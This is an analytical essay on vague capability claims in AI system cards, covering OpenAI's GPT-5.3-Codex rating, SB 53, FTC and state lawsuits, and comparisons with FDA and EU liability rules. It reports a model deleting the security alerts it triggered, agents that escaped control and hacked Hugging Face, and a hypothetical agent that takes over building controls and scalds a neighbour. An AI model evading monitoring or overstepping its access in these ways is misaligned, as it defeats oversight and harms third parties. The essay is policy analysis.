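The last row of the table shows that OpenAI can make a claim specific enough for evidence to contradict. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, it said it could not rule out High capability in cybersecurity, but that the evidence allowed it to rule out High capability in AI self-improvement. The self-improvement threshold is also loosely defined, but a team that gave the model several weeks of a mid-career research engineer's work and got good results would have strong evidence against that claim.

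### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "ambiguous" framework

OpenAI had substantial evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex when it released the model on 5 February 2026. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated networks, while GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. In one, it found a key in a log file, used it to delete the security alerts it had triggered, and then finished the task. OpenAI's designers hadn't intended this to be possible and fixed the flaw. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular. OpenAI called the network results "consistent with" High capability, another phrase that neither success nor failure by later testers would contradict.

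Still, the rating led OpenAI to introduce automatic monitoring of cybersecurity conversations and to ask people who often use the riskiest functions to verify their identity. Outsiders can check whether a company has taken such steps, even if they can't check a claim worded as "cannot rule out". The Midas Project's complaint was about one such step.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports an allegation that the Midas Project made in February. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards when a model with High cybersecurity skills is in use inside the company, to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently not put these safeguards in place, which would breach SB 53 because the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

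OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a note near the end of the card, writing that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any High model used internally needs these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when High cybersecurity skills occur "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability, but also that the company had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes.

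OpenAI narrowed the rule with a condition that it could not measure well. The evidence in its system card was mixed. The US government's AI institute found that the model kept making progress on hard hacking tasks over tens of hours. Irregular found that, against instructions, the model often gave up or asked for hints, and Irregular had to make it resume. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

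Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. An older reading is better evidence, because its author had no stake in the later argument. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2025 revision, describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers the safeguards against misalignment, and mentions no further condition. One short summary can't show that the condition was absent, but it suggests that the reading OpenAI later called mistaken was natural.

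By early December, neither the California Attorney General's office nor a court had publicly ruled on the allegation in the complaint. The office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. Johnston raised the point again after the Hugging Face attack because the models involved had worked on their own for days. But those models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased system, so the attack doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

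### Laws against false statements

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exemption while narrowing the bill. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

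Critics say the ban encourages silence, because a developer that never discusses catastrophic risk can't mislead anyone about it. Defenders reply that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject, and that the law requires large developers to say something about it in the transparency report for each new model. A system card can serve as that report, so the ban covers what the developer writes there about catastrophic risk. The critics' argument is stronger for interviews and blog posts, which no law requires.

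The exemption should protect a developer that tested properly, published a firm limit and turned out to be wrong, so the legal part of L in the payoff calculation applies mainly to dishonest or careless claims. But the developer may have to prove that its statement was reasonable, and "cannot rule out" is much easier to defend than "at most one attempt in ten". The committee also notes that the law sets no standard for the disclosures, so a vague summary may well comply.

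The law had other gaps. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this omission a mistake. According to the committee's summary, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

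California has since turned to older laws. The Attorney General sent OpenAI a subpoena in September and sued in November (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The cover of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53, although an unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control. Florida's Attorney General has also sued OpenAI, alleging that it concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal warnings.

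California argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A developer's warnings can therefore help prove that it should have taken more care. That seems fair, since a company that knows about a danger should act on it. But a cautious lawyer could advise the developer to make future warnings vaguer.

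The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating as well. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that the agency had then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

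The FTC could treat vague wording more strictly than California. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a seller whose claim has several meanings to reasonable consumers is responsible for any meaning that is false. The agency doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to mislead, and it can treat an omission as deceptive. It is unclear whether the policy covers system cards, because a claim has to matter to consumers and few consumers read system cards.

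### The case for the developers

Scientists should say when they don't know something, and an honest statement of uncertainty rules out very little. "Cannot rule out" was a fair summary of OpenAI's mixed evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex. It was also the less convenient wording for OpenAI, which could have kept writing "does not reach" because it didn't regard good benchmark results as sufficient for a High rating. Instead, it rated the model High and added safeguards that inconvenienced some paying customers.

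Published scores are also evidence against the idea that developers hide dangerous capabilities. Some forecasters in AI Digest's survey expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, but the best published Cybench score was 20 points above the median forecast. Anthropic then described Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills as a leap, and OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

But high scores are also good advertising. Lawrence Chan describes how labs select flattering numbers for their announcements in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024). OpenAI reported 88.7% for GPT-4o on a general knowledge test after letting it reason step by step, while the models it was compared with answered directly. Tested like the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. A hacking score can also impress security customers, so publishing one isn't strong evidence of candour.

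Biology is a better test, because few customers pay for help with weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology, and Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, although neither company was sure that its model had crossed the threshold. Both accepted costs for little commercial reward, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to look safe.

But Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first safety policy, describes pressure in the other direction. Gallagher quotes him explaining why the company gave up its binding commitments. He says the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced a commercially ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. His account is still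 useful because he has strong reason to present the company well.

### Motive or ignorance?

Vague wording looks the same whether the developer is hiding something or doesn't know. Some other evidence could separate the two.

The best evidence of whether a developer was deliberately vague would be internal records from before release. If staff wrote "we think there's a 60% chance that this model is High" and the card said "cannot rule out", the vagueness was a choice. If the staff's notes were equally uncertain, it was probably honest. OpenAI had more precise information than it published in at least one case, the pass rate it required on CVE-Bench. California's subpoenas could produce more of these records, but the state complains that it has received mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents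 more than 80 times during testing.

Whether later clarifications reduce or increase a company's obligations is another clue. Suppose a company clarifies ten unclear commitments, and nine of the clarifications reduce its obligations. If each were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would do so about 1% of the time. But companies write rules with their own plans in mind, so honest clarifications will also tend to favour them. Dated drafts showing the original intent would be more convincing. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, a 2025 draft that mentioned long-range autonomy as a condition would largely settle the argument in OpenAI's favour.

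OpenAI explained its wording on the day it released the first model to which the rule applied, about ten months after publishing the framework. This timing is also ambiguous, because it looks convenient but people often discover that a rule is unclear only when they first have to use it.

A third sign is that a developer holds bad news to a stricter standard of evidence than good news. Lawrence Chan gives the example of OpenAI's test of whether GPT-4 could help people plan a biological attack. OpenAI divided the task into five stages, and students did better with the model at three of them and experts at all five. Because it was running five tests, OpenAI made the threshold for statistical significance five times stricter at each stage, and it reported no significant effect. Chan says that adding the stages together gives a significant result, and argues that this is the right measure because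 an attacker needs all five.

The correction is standard practice for separate questions, so a careful statistician could have applied it in good faith. It would support that explanation if OpenAI applied equally strict corrections when announcing that a model beats its competitors. Its treatment of GPT-4o suggests that it doesn't always judge favorable results that strictly. But Chan cautions that exaggerated claims are not necessarily deliberate, because measuring a model's performance is difficult.

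### Remedies, tried on OpenAI's sentences

Courts often read an unclear insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it and could have been clearer. Applied to system cards, this rule would give the vague sentence a penalty of its own. If v is the chance that someone contradicts it under the strict reading, the firm limit pays when

T > (q − v)L

With the invented numbers and a penalty of $80 million, the developer does better with a precise claim than a vague one once v is above 7.5%. If the strict reading makes the vague claim as easy to contradict as the precise one, the developer does better with the precise claim at any penalty.

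The rule works well for the Midas Project's complaint. If OpenAI's framework was ambiguous, the reading that requires safeguards would apply, and OpenAI would have had to add them or revise the framework before release. The rule also works for "reasonably hardened targets", which a strict reader would take to include an ordinary company network with basic monitoring. It doesn't help with "cannot rule out", because that phrase is clear. It could also penalize developers for honest drafting mistakes, so it would be sensible to exempt wording that a developer corrects before anyone relies on it.

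Another remedy is to count an ability as unexpected unless the card specifically lists it. The claim "very capable in the cybersecurity domain" would then not cover an ability to attack industrial controllers. This helps only if finding an unexpected ability creates a duty, such as retesting the model or revising the card. If it instead excuses the developer, the developer would benefit from listing nothing.

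The obvious way for a developer to cheat is to list every ability. Drug regulators have met a similar problem with warnings that apply to a whole class of medicines. Requiring developers to give each ability a probability, and scoring their accuracy, could discourage this padding, as the interval score discourages overly wide ranges. Under the Brier score, each forecast scores the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the ability turns up and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a card lists 200 abilities and ten turn up. A developer that gave each a 30% chance would score 22 in total, while one that gave each 5% would score 9.5. Padding would therefore worsen a developer's score, although a regulator would still need to attach consequences to it.

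The most useful remedy is to require developers to say what would change their minds. STREAM already asks for this, but none of the three companies that Reed and colleagues checked had done it. It is the only one of these remedies that works on claims that a developer "cannot rule out" a capability. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could have written that it would confirm the High rating if anyone got the model through two of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios within a year, and would consider withdrawing it if five expert teams with a stated budget all failed. These conditions are invented, but OpenAI had everything it needed to write its own. Later findings could then count for or against the rating, even if the company was uncertain on release day.

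A developer required to state what would change its mind could choose conditions that nobody will ever meet or test. An outside body would have to recognise and reject those conditions, which would take expertise. Gallagher goes further and wants outsiders to write the standards, as an independent board does for company accounts in the United States. An auditor who checks a company against its own weak rules will pass it. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites as an opposing view, argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. That is a good reason not to put a list of benchmarks into law, but this requirement would leave the choice of benchmarks to the developer.

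## How drug regulation decides what counts as unexpected

A company that tests a new drug on people in the United States judges surprises against a document it wrote itself. This is the investigator brochure, in which the company, called the sponsor, tells the doctors running the trial, called investigators, what it knows about the drug and its risks. Under section 312.32 of Title 21, *IND safety reporting* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a reaction is unexpected if the brochure does not list it, or does not list it "at the specificity or severity that has been observed". (IND stands for "investigational new drug".)

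The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the rule, wrote in *Safety Reporting Requirements for INDs and BA/BE Studies* (2012) that the definition of an unexpected event "relies entirely" on what the brochure lists for the drug under test. The sponsor's private beliefs and outside experts' predictions don't affect whether an event counts as unexpected. The FDA has since replaced that guidance, but the definition is the same.

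A sponsor must tell the FDA and every investigator about an unexpected reaction if it is also serious (for example, it puts somebody in hospital) and some evidence suggests the drug caused it. The sponsor has 15 calendar days after deciding that a reaction qualifies, or seven days after first hearing of it if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. The five regulators compared in *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* all use deadlines of seven and 15 days.

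### Why vague wording gives a sponsor little cover

In the regulation's first example, the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, an early sign of liver trouble, or hepatitis, which is inflammation of the liver. If a patient then develops hepatic necrosis, in which liver tissue dies, the reaction is unexpected because it is more severe. In the second example, the brochure lists only "cerebral vascular accidents" (strokes). A clot that travels to the brain, or inflammation of the brain's blood vessels, is then unexpected because it is more specific than the listed term.

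A reaction can also be unexpected because it is both more specific and more severe than the one listed. FDA's draft guidance *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021) gives the example of a patient who develops Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels, when the brochure lists erythema, a reddening of the skin.

A sponsor that uses a broad term has more to report, because fewer findings then count as expected. The opposite is usually true of AI system cards, because a phrase like "very capable" covers almost any later finding.

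The FDA is equally strict about warnings that cover a whole class of drugs. ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure, are known to cause angioedema, a dangerous swelling under the skin. The brochure for a new ACE inhibitor would mention this as an effect of the class. But if a patient in the trial develops angioedema, under the FDA's draft it counts as unexpected until the brochure lists it as occurring with this particular drug. The same rule applies to reactions that the sponsor predicted from how the drug acts on the body, and to harms seen only in animals.

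Under the FDA's rule, "unexpected" means "not yet documented for this drug", which is far from the word's ordinary meaning. Suppose the sponsor had privately put the chance of seeing angioedema in a large trial at 90%. When a case occurs, its surprisal is only 0.15 bits, so it would not be unexpected under a probability rule, but it is under the FDA's. This suits the regulator's purpose, because the first real case confirms a prediction about the drug, and the people running the trial may need to act on it.

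A probability rule would be more useful for listed reactions that occur more often than the brochure states. Under the draft guidance, a listed reaction is unexpected if its rate is "meaningfully higher" than the listed one, and the regulation separately requires sponsors to report any clinically important increase in the rate of a serious reaction. Neither gives a numerical threshold. As an invented example, suppose a brochure lists severe liver damage in one patient per 1,000, and a trial with 1,000 patients has four cases. If the listed rate were right, four or more cases would occur only about 2% of the time.

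The FDA finalised the draft in December 2025. FDA (2025) describes the changes as new advice on comparing groups of patients, help for small programmes and rare diseases, updated filing instructions and editorial fixes. The final version's test for a report has the same three conditions, as quoted by Eglovitch (2025) in *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators*.

### Too many reports, and the fear of padded lists

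A strict definition of "unexpected" could give a regulator too many reports to handle, because a brochure leaves out most of the things that can go wrong in a trial. Heart attacks are common among older people, for instance, but the brochure shouldn't list them unless somebody suspects that the drug causes them. The FDA calls such events "anticipated" rather than "expected". They still count as unexpected, but one heart attack in an elderly patient isn't evidence against the drug, so the sponsor shouldn't report it on its own. The sponsor compares treated and untreated patients, and reports the heart attacks if the comparison suggests that the drug is causing them.

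The causation test therefore keeps the number of reports down, and the FDA nearly gave it up. In 2003 it proposed that sponsors should suspect a drug whenever its role in an event "cannot be ruled out". According to *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010), nearly all the comments opposed this definition. Companies and others pointed out that nobody can completely rule out a drug's role, so sponsors would have to report almost every serious unexpected event, and real warnings would be harder to spot. The FDA agreed and instead required evidence suggesting that the drug caused the event. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" wording for GPT-5.3-Codex has the same weakness.

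The evidence a sponsor needs to link an event to a drug depends on the event. One case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome is enough, because the condition is rare and strongly associated with drugs. A torn tendon in a young adult may take more than one case. For heart attacks in the elderly, the sponsor needs a comparison between groups.

Under the rule in force before 2010, sponsors often sent the FDA uninformative reports. In its 2012 guidance, the agency wrote that reviewing them had drained resources, and it mainly blamed how sponsors had interpreted the old rule's causation test. In the same guidance, it agreed to accept some reports of single cases that it didn't require, because sponsors were worried about leaving them out. The problem continued after the rule changed. A later study by FDA staff is titled *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*.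 According to the Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*, only 14% of the urgent reports sent to the agency's cancer office were informative. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the FDA researchers wanted sponsors to find out why they report too much. RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025), a summary of the final guidance, still describes reducing over-reporting as one of the guidance's aims.

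The opposite worry is that sponsors will list everything, since a listed reaction no longer needs an urgent report. Several people raised this in their comments on the 2003 proposal. The FDA replied that long lists of events the drug probably didn't cause would be inappropriate, because they would dilute the important warnings and might put patients at risk. Both sides were discussing a risk they foresaw, and neither estimated how often sponsors pad their brochures.

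The FDA's main protection against sponsors padding the brochure with theoretical risks is that a reaction counts as expected only after somebody has observed it with this drug and the sponsor suspects that the drug caused it. The sponsor must also keep sending urgent reports of a new reaction after the first case, until it has updated the brochure.

The sponsor still decides whether a reaction matches the brochure. One commenter called the severity standard vague, and the FDA conceded that applying it takes judgement.

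### Europe's separate list

European regulators require sponsors to judge reactions against a list called the reference safety information. For a drug still in development, this list is normally a section of the investigator's brochure. *Position Paper on Reference Safety Information* (2016), from the European drug industry's trade body EFPIA, quotes the requirement that sponsors clearly identify the section. For a drug already on sale in the EU and used as approved, the list is the side-effects section of the official product summary. According to the Danish Medicines Agency, a reaction is expected if it appears in that section and unexpected otherwise.

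A separate list lets a sponsor warn investigators about something without making it expected. *Publication of the updated CTFG Q&A Reference Safety Information (RSI) document*, from the Belgian regulator FAMHP, advises including only expected serious reactions in the section. The ECA Academy's *Updated Version of the Clinical Trials Regulation Questions & Answers Paper* explains that the section should be a table giving each reaction's frequency and using the standard terms of MedDRA, an international medical dictionary. Two sponsors who see the same liver reaction should then record it under the same name.

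Under international guidance for marketed drugs, a fatal reaction is unexpected unless the official product information lists it as potentially fatal. If a patient dies of hepatitis and the product information lists only "hepatitis", the death counts as unexpected.

Regulators have also disagreed about which version of the list applies to the annual safety reports that trial sponsors send them. Rechtsteiner (2022), who works in drug safety at Boehringer Ingelheim, describes the resulting confusion. International guidance told sponsors to use the list in effect when the reporting year began. The CTFG, a group of European national regulators, told them to use the most recently approved list and treat it as if it had been in effect from the start. The British regulator kept to the version actually in force at the start of the year, so that the year's data had a fixed baseline.

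Suppose the reporting year begins on 1 August with version 5 of the brochure in force. In September the sponsor submits version 6, which adds hepatic necrosis, and regulators approve it in November. Two patients develop hepatic necrosis, one in October and one in February.

| | October case | February case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent report | Unexpected, because version 5 still applies | Expected, because version 6 applies |
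| Annual report, CTFG's instruction | Expected | Expected |
| Annual report, British instruction | Unexpected | Unexpected |

CTFG's approach changes the assessment of the October case after the fact, which defeats the purpose of preserving a baseline. Defenders of the approach argue that the newer list reflects the same data as the previous annual report, while the older one is a year out of date. That is a good reason to use the newer list to assess the drug's current safety, but a poor reason to use it to decide what the sponsor expected in October.

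In Europe, a change to a drug's list of expected side effects applies to urgent reports only once regulators have approved it, whereas AI developers can edit their system cards without anyone's approval.

### A model card under the drug rule

Suppose an AI developer had to follow the FDA's rule, with its model card serving as the brochure. The card, findings and deadlines in this example are invented.

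The card has a table of the abilities that the developer has demonstrated in this model, with the test that showed each one. Elsewhere, the developer writes that "models of this generation are getting better at attacking industrial equipment". Two months after release, a security firm tells the developer that the model has written a working attack on a controller used in water-treatment plants.

The developer first considers whether the ability is serious, which it is because such an attack could cut off a town's water. It then looks for the ability in the table and finds only the general remark about models of this generation. That remark is like the class warning about angioedema, so the ability is unexpected for this model.

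Next, the developer needs evidence that the model was responsible, because the firm's engineers may have done the hard parts themselves. A transcript of the model doing the work from start to finish would be enough, just as one case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome is for a drug. Otherwise, the firm could give similar engineers the same task and the same amount of time without the model.

If the evidence holds up, the developer has 15 days to tell the regulator and should also add the ability to the table, with the date and the conditions under which the firm demonstrated it. Until the developer updates the table, it has to report every similar attack that other people get from the model.

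| What the card contains | Later finding | Verdict | Closest drug case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds common flaws in small web applications | Finds unknown flaws in a major browser | Unexpected: more severe | Hepatic necrosis, with only hepatitis listed |
| "Strong cyber abilities" | Hides its activity from intrusion-detection software | Unexpected: more specific | Inflamed brain vessels, with only strokes listed |
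| "Models of this generation are getting better at attacking industrial equipment" | Attacks a water-plant controller | Unexpected: class only | Angioedema with a new ACE inhibitor |
| Succeeds in 10% of attempts on a simulated office network | Succeeds in 40% with the same tools | Unexpected: higher rate | A listed reaction that occurs much more often |
| Finds common flaws in small web applications | Finds one in an online shop's code | Expected | A listed reaction at the listed severity |

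The drug rule would also give developers less credit for warnings. Most people would say that OpenAI's warning before it released GPT-6 Astra made the model's hacking ability expected. Under the drug rule, that ability would have stayed unexpected until OpenAI had demonstrated it in Astra and listed it. A correct guess would therefore not reduce a developer's reporting, which removes most of the reason to pad the card with guesses.

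Under FDA regulation, a safety report doesn't count as an admission that the drug caused the harm, and this rule is also worth copying. California is citing OpenAI's past warnings as evidence that the company should have foreseen an attack. Developers would probably report sooner if their reports to the regulator didn't count as admissions, though the state could still use other evidence against a careless company.

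### Where the parallel fails

The drug rule depends on a shared vocabulary. Doctors broadly agree that hepatic necrosis is worse than hepatitis, and MedDRA gives both standard names. There is no agreed list of AI abilities or order of severity. A security firm might describe its finding as "writes exploits", "writes exploits for industrial controllers" or "writes exploits for this model of controller". The broadest description would probably match something in the system card, and the narrowest almost never would, so whoever chooses the description largely decides whether the finding counts as unexpected. A regulator could publish a standard list and require developers to use it, but the list would need constant revision and would miss any kind of ability nobody had thought of.

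Drug reactions also happen to patients without anybody trying to cause them, whereas the abilities a model shows depend on how well somebody elicits them. A rate of one in 1,000 patients reflects the drug and the people who take it, but a rate of one in 1,000 attempts may depend more on the prompts than on the model. Dose is probably the closest equivalent in medicine, and the FDA counts harm from an overdose as an adverse event. But doctors can measure a dose in milligrams, while there is no single unit for three months of clever prompting. Developers would have to record the conditions of every test in the card, and the regulator would have to decide how much extra effort makes a finding count as new.

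Drug sponsors have to report animal and laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, including findings from other researchers, within the same 15 days as drug reactions. A security firm's demonstration of an AI capability on its own test equipment is fairly similar to such a finding. The difference between an actual injury and a demonstrated ability therefore matters less than it may seem.

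The hardest part of drug regulation to copy for AI is how sponsors learn about serious events. In a drug trial, investigators know who is taking part, watch those patients, and have to report serious events to the sponsor. A released model may have millions of users with no duty to report what they find, and those who discover how to attack a water plant have good reason to keep quiet. If the developer has published the model's weights, people can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see how they use it.

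## What could have been known at release: the development-risks defence

When a defective product injures somebody in the European Union, its producer usually has to pay, even if it took every possible precaution. One exception is the development-risks defence, which frees a producer from liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anybody to discover the defect. A new EU directive counts software as a product, so AI models placed on the market from 9 December 2026 fall under these rules.

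The development-risks defence matters only when a product has caused damage and a court must decide who pays for it. If a researcher shows in a laboratory that a model can take over a heating system, nobody has a claim and no court will consider the defence, however surprising the discovery is. The defence is still relevant to unexpected capabilities, because a court that applies it has to decide what somebody could have known about a product, and by what date.

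### From thalidomide to the 1985 compromise

The defence grew out of arguments over thalidomide, a sedative that a German company sold from 1957. Doctors prescribed it to pregnant women for nausea, and about 4,000 babies in Germany were born with malformations. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, traces how lawmakers disagreed about liability for harm that nobody could have detected in advance. Germany's Medicines Act of 1976 made drug companies pay for such harm. A draft European directive of the same year would have made producers of all products liable for it, but in 1979 the European Parliament asked for an exemption. The directive that member states agreed on in 1985 gave producers the defence in Article 7(e) and let each state remove it under Article 15(1)(b).

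Thalidomide would have been a difficult case for this defence. According to Izquierdo Grau, the company had not tested the drug on animals or in clinical trials before selling it. A test in 1957 could have found the harm or missed it, depending on the animal, because rabbits show the malformations but rats and mice mostly don't. Similarly, whether testers find a dangerous ability in an AI model depends on how they try to elicit it.

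### What each side has to prove

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces the 1985 directive. Article 4(1) includes software among products, and according to Recital 13, part of the explanatory introduction, this covers AI systems accessed through the cloud. Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

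Under Article 10(1), the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to show that the company was careless.

Article 6 covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data. It excludes data used for work and property used only for work. Companies can't claim, so Hugging Face could not have used these rules after OpenAI's models hacked it. Somebody who lost a job because a chatbot made a false statement about them couldn't claim either, because purely financial losses don't count.

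A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and any ability it has to keep learning after release.

An ordinary claimant could hardly prove a defect in an AI model without help, and Articles 9 and 10 provide some:

- Once the claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect.
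- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
- If the claimant has proved a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

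The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Under recital 48, the claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how an AI system works.

Disclosure could matter most for AI, because developers keep many of their test results private. A court could order a developer to produce something like the internal capabilities report that Anthropic gave its board for Claude Opus 4. The law firm Reed Smith also warns clients in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that messages from in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU countries.

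If the claimant succeeds, the company can use the defence in Article 11(1)(e) by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered, either when it released the product or while the product was under its control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, so a model that runs on the developer's own servers stays under its control until the developer retires it.

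Recital 52 of the directive mentions only the period of control, although the "or" between release and the period of control in the directive might suggest that a developer need only prove its case for release day. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German bill to implement the directive, uses the later date. Under sections 8 and 9, a company that keeps control of its product has to show that nobody could have discovered the defect by the time the product left its control. A developer of a hosted model therefore has to keep up with new research, much as the EU Code of Practice expects signatories to update their Model Reports.

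Article 11 also normally exempts a company from liability if the defect probably appeared after release, but not if the defect came from software, an update or the lack of a safety update within the company's control.

### When a risk assessment changes the law that applies

The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Models released earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one, so a large update in 2027 could bring an older model under the new rules.

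Where existing product-safety rules don't define a substantial modification, Article 4(18) sets two conditions. The change must increase or alter the danger, and it must affect the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen in its initial risk assessment. The developer's risk assessment is therefore a legal baseline. If it predicted that better tools would improve the model's hacking, adding those tools might not count as a substantial modification.

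Claims normally expire ten years after release, but a substantial modification restarts that period. A developer could gain by writing an assessment that foresees every possible improvement, so that none would count as a substantial modification. This resembles the padding problem in drug brochures. The gain would be small, though, because the developer remains liable for defects in updates it controls.

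### The most advanced accessible knowledge

The leading judgment on the defence is *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 1997. Under British law, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission sued because it thought this test would excuse companies that had merely behaved reasonably.

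The Court held that the defence depends on the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, not on the industry's usual practice or what the particular producer knew. It still dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that British courts would misapply the law.

Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, illustrated accessibility with the example of a study by a researcher in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal. A European company could hardly be expected to find it. Izquierdo Grau points out that machine translation and AI now make it harder to excuse a company for missing such a study.

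Tesauro also thought that a single expert's warning could be enough to make a risk foreseeable, even if most scientists disagreed. On that view, AI developers would have little chance of succeeding with the defence, because somebody has predicted almost every dangerous ability in a paper or a blog post. The Court did not explicitly go that far, but its test is stricter than both the developer-relative and the field-relative standard, since the best-informed expert may know about a danger that most informed people would not have predicted.

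### A known risk that nobody could detect

In *A and Others v National Blood Authority* (2001), the High Court in London heard claims from people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions and blood products. Doctors had known for years that some donated blood carried the infection, but at first they had no test to show which bags were infected.

Mr Justice Burton ruled that the defence did not apply, because a producer that knows about a risk, or should know about it from accessible information, supplies the product at its own risk even if it can't identify the dangerous items. An Amsterdam court had reached the opposite result in 1999, accepting the defence for blood infected with HIV that the available tests could not detect. Burton's judgment is an example of how narrowly a court can interpret the defence, though it does not bind courts in the EU and later English judges have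 disagreed with other parts of it.

German courts reach a similar result in a different way. Wagner (2026), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, written evidence to the German parliament, explains that the Federal Court of Justice allows the defence for faults in design or instructions but not for manufacturing defects in individual items. An AI model's hidden ability is more like a design fault because it exists in every copy, so a German court could consider the defence.

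Under Burton's approach, a developer's hedged statements about a risk would count against it. A claimant could cite OpenAI's "cannot rule out" wording for GPT-5.3-Codex to show that the company knew of the risk. Vague wording may therefore cost a company money in court even if it protects the company from being proved wrong.

Whether a developer can use the defence depends largely on how specific the known risk must be. The blood service knew about a particular infection in a particular product, whereas AI developers know more generally that models often turn out to have abilities that testers missed. If that general knowledge counts as knowing the risk, no AI developer will be able to use the defence. Otherwise, courts will have to decide how closely an earlier warning must match the ability that caused the harm.

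### The scalded neighbour

Suppose a German developer releases an AI agent on 15 January 2027. Its system card states that the agent "cannot find or exploit unknown flaws in building controls without expert help". In July, a tenant who can't log in to her building's hot-water app asks the agent to fix the problem. The agent finds an unknown flaw in the controller, uses it to take control and sets the water temperature far too high. A neighbour is badly scalded in the shower and sues the developer.

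The neighbour would argue that the defect is the combination of an ability to find security flaws and missing safeguards, in a product sold to ordinary people. The ability alone isn't a defect, since security firms pay for it. Her case is good because the tenant's request was lawful and foreseeable, and people are entitled to expect that an agent won't break into a building's controls to fulfil it. In recital 32, the European Parliament and Council wrote that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm.

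The system card strengthens her case because the way a company presents a product affects how much safety people can expect. It doesn't matter that she never read the card, since the test is what the public can expect. The maker of the controller may be liable too, because a security flaw can make a product defective. If both companies are liable, she could claim the whole amount from either.

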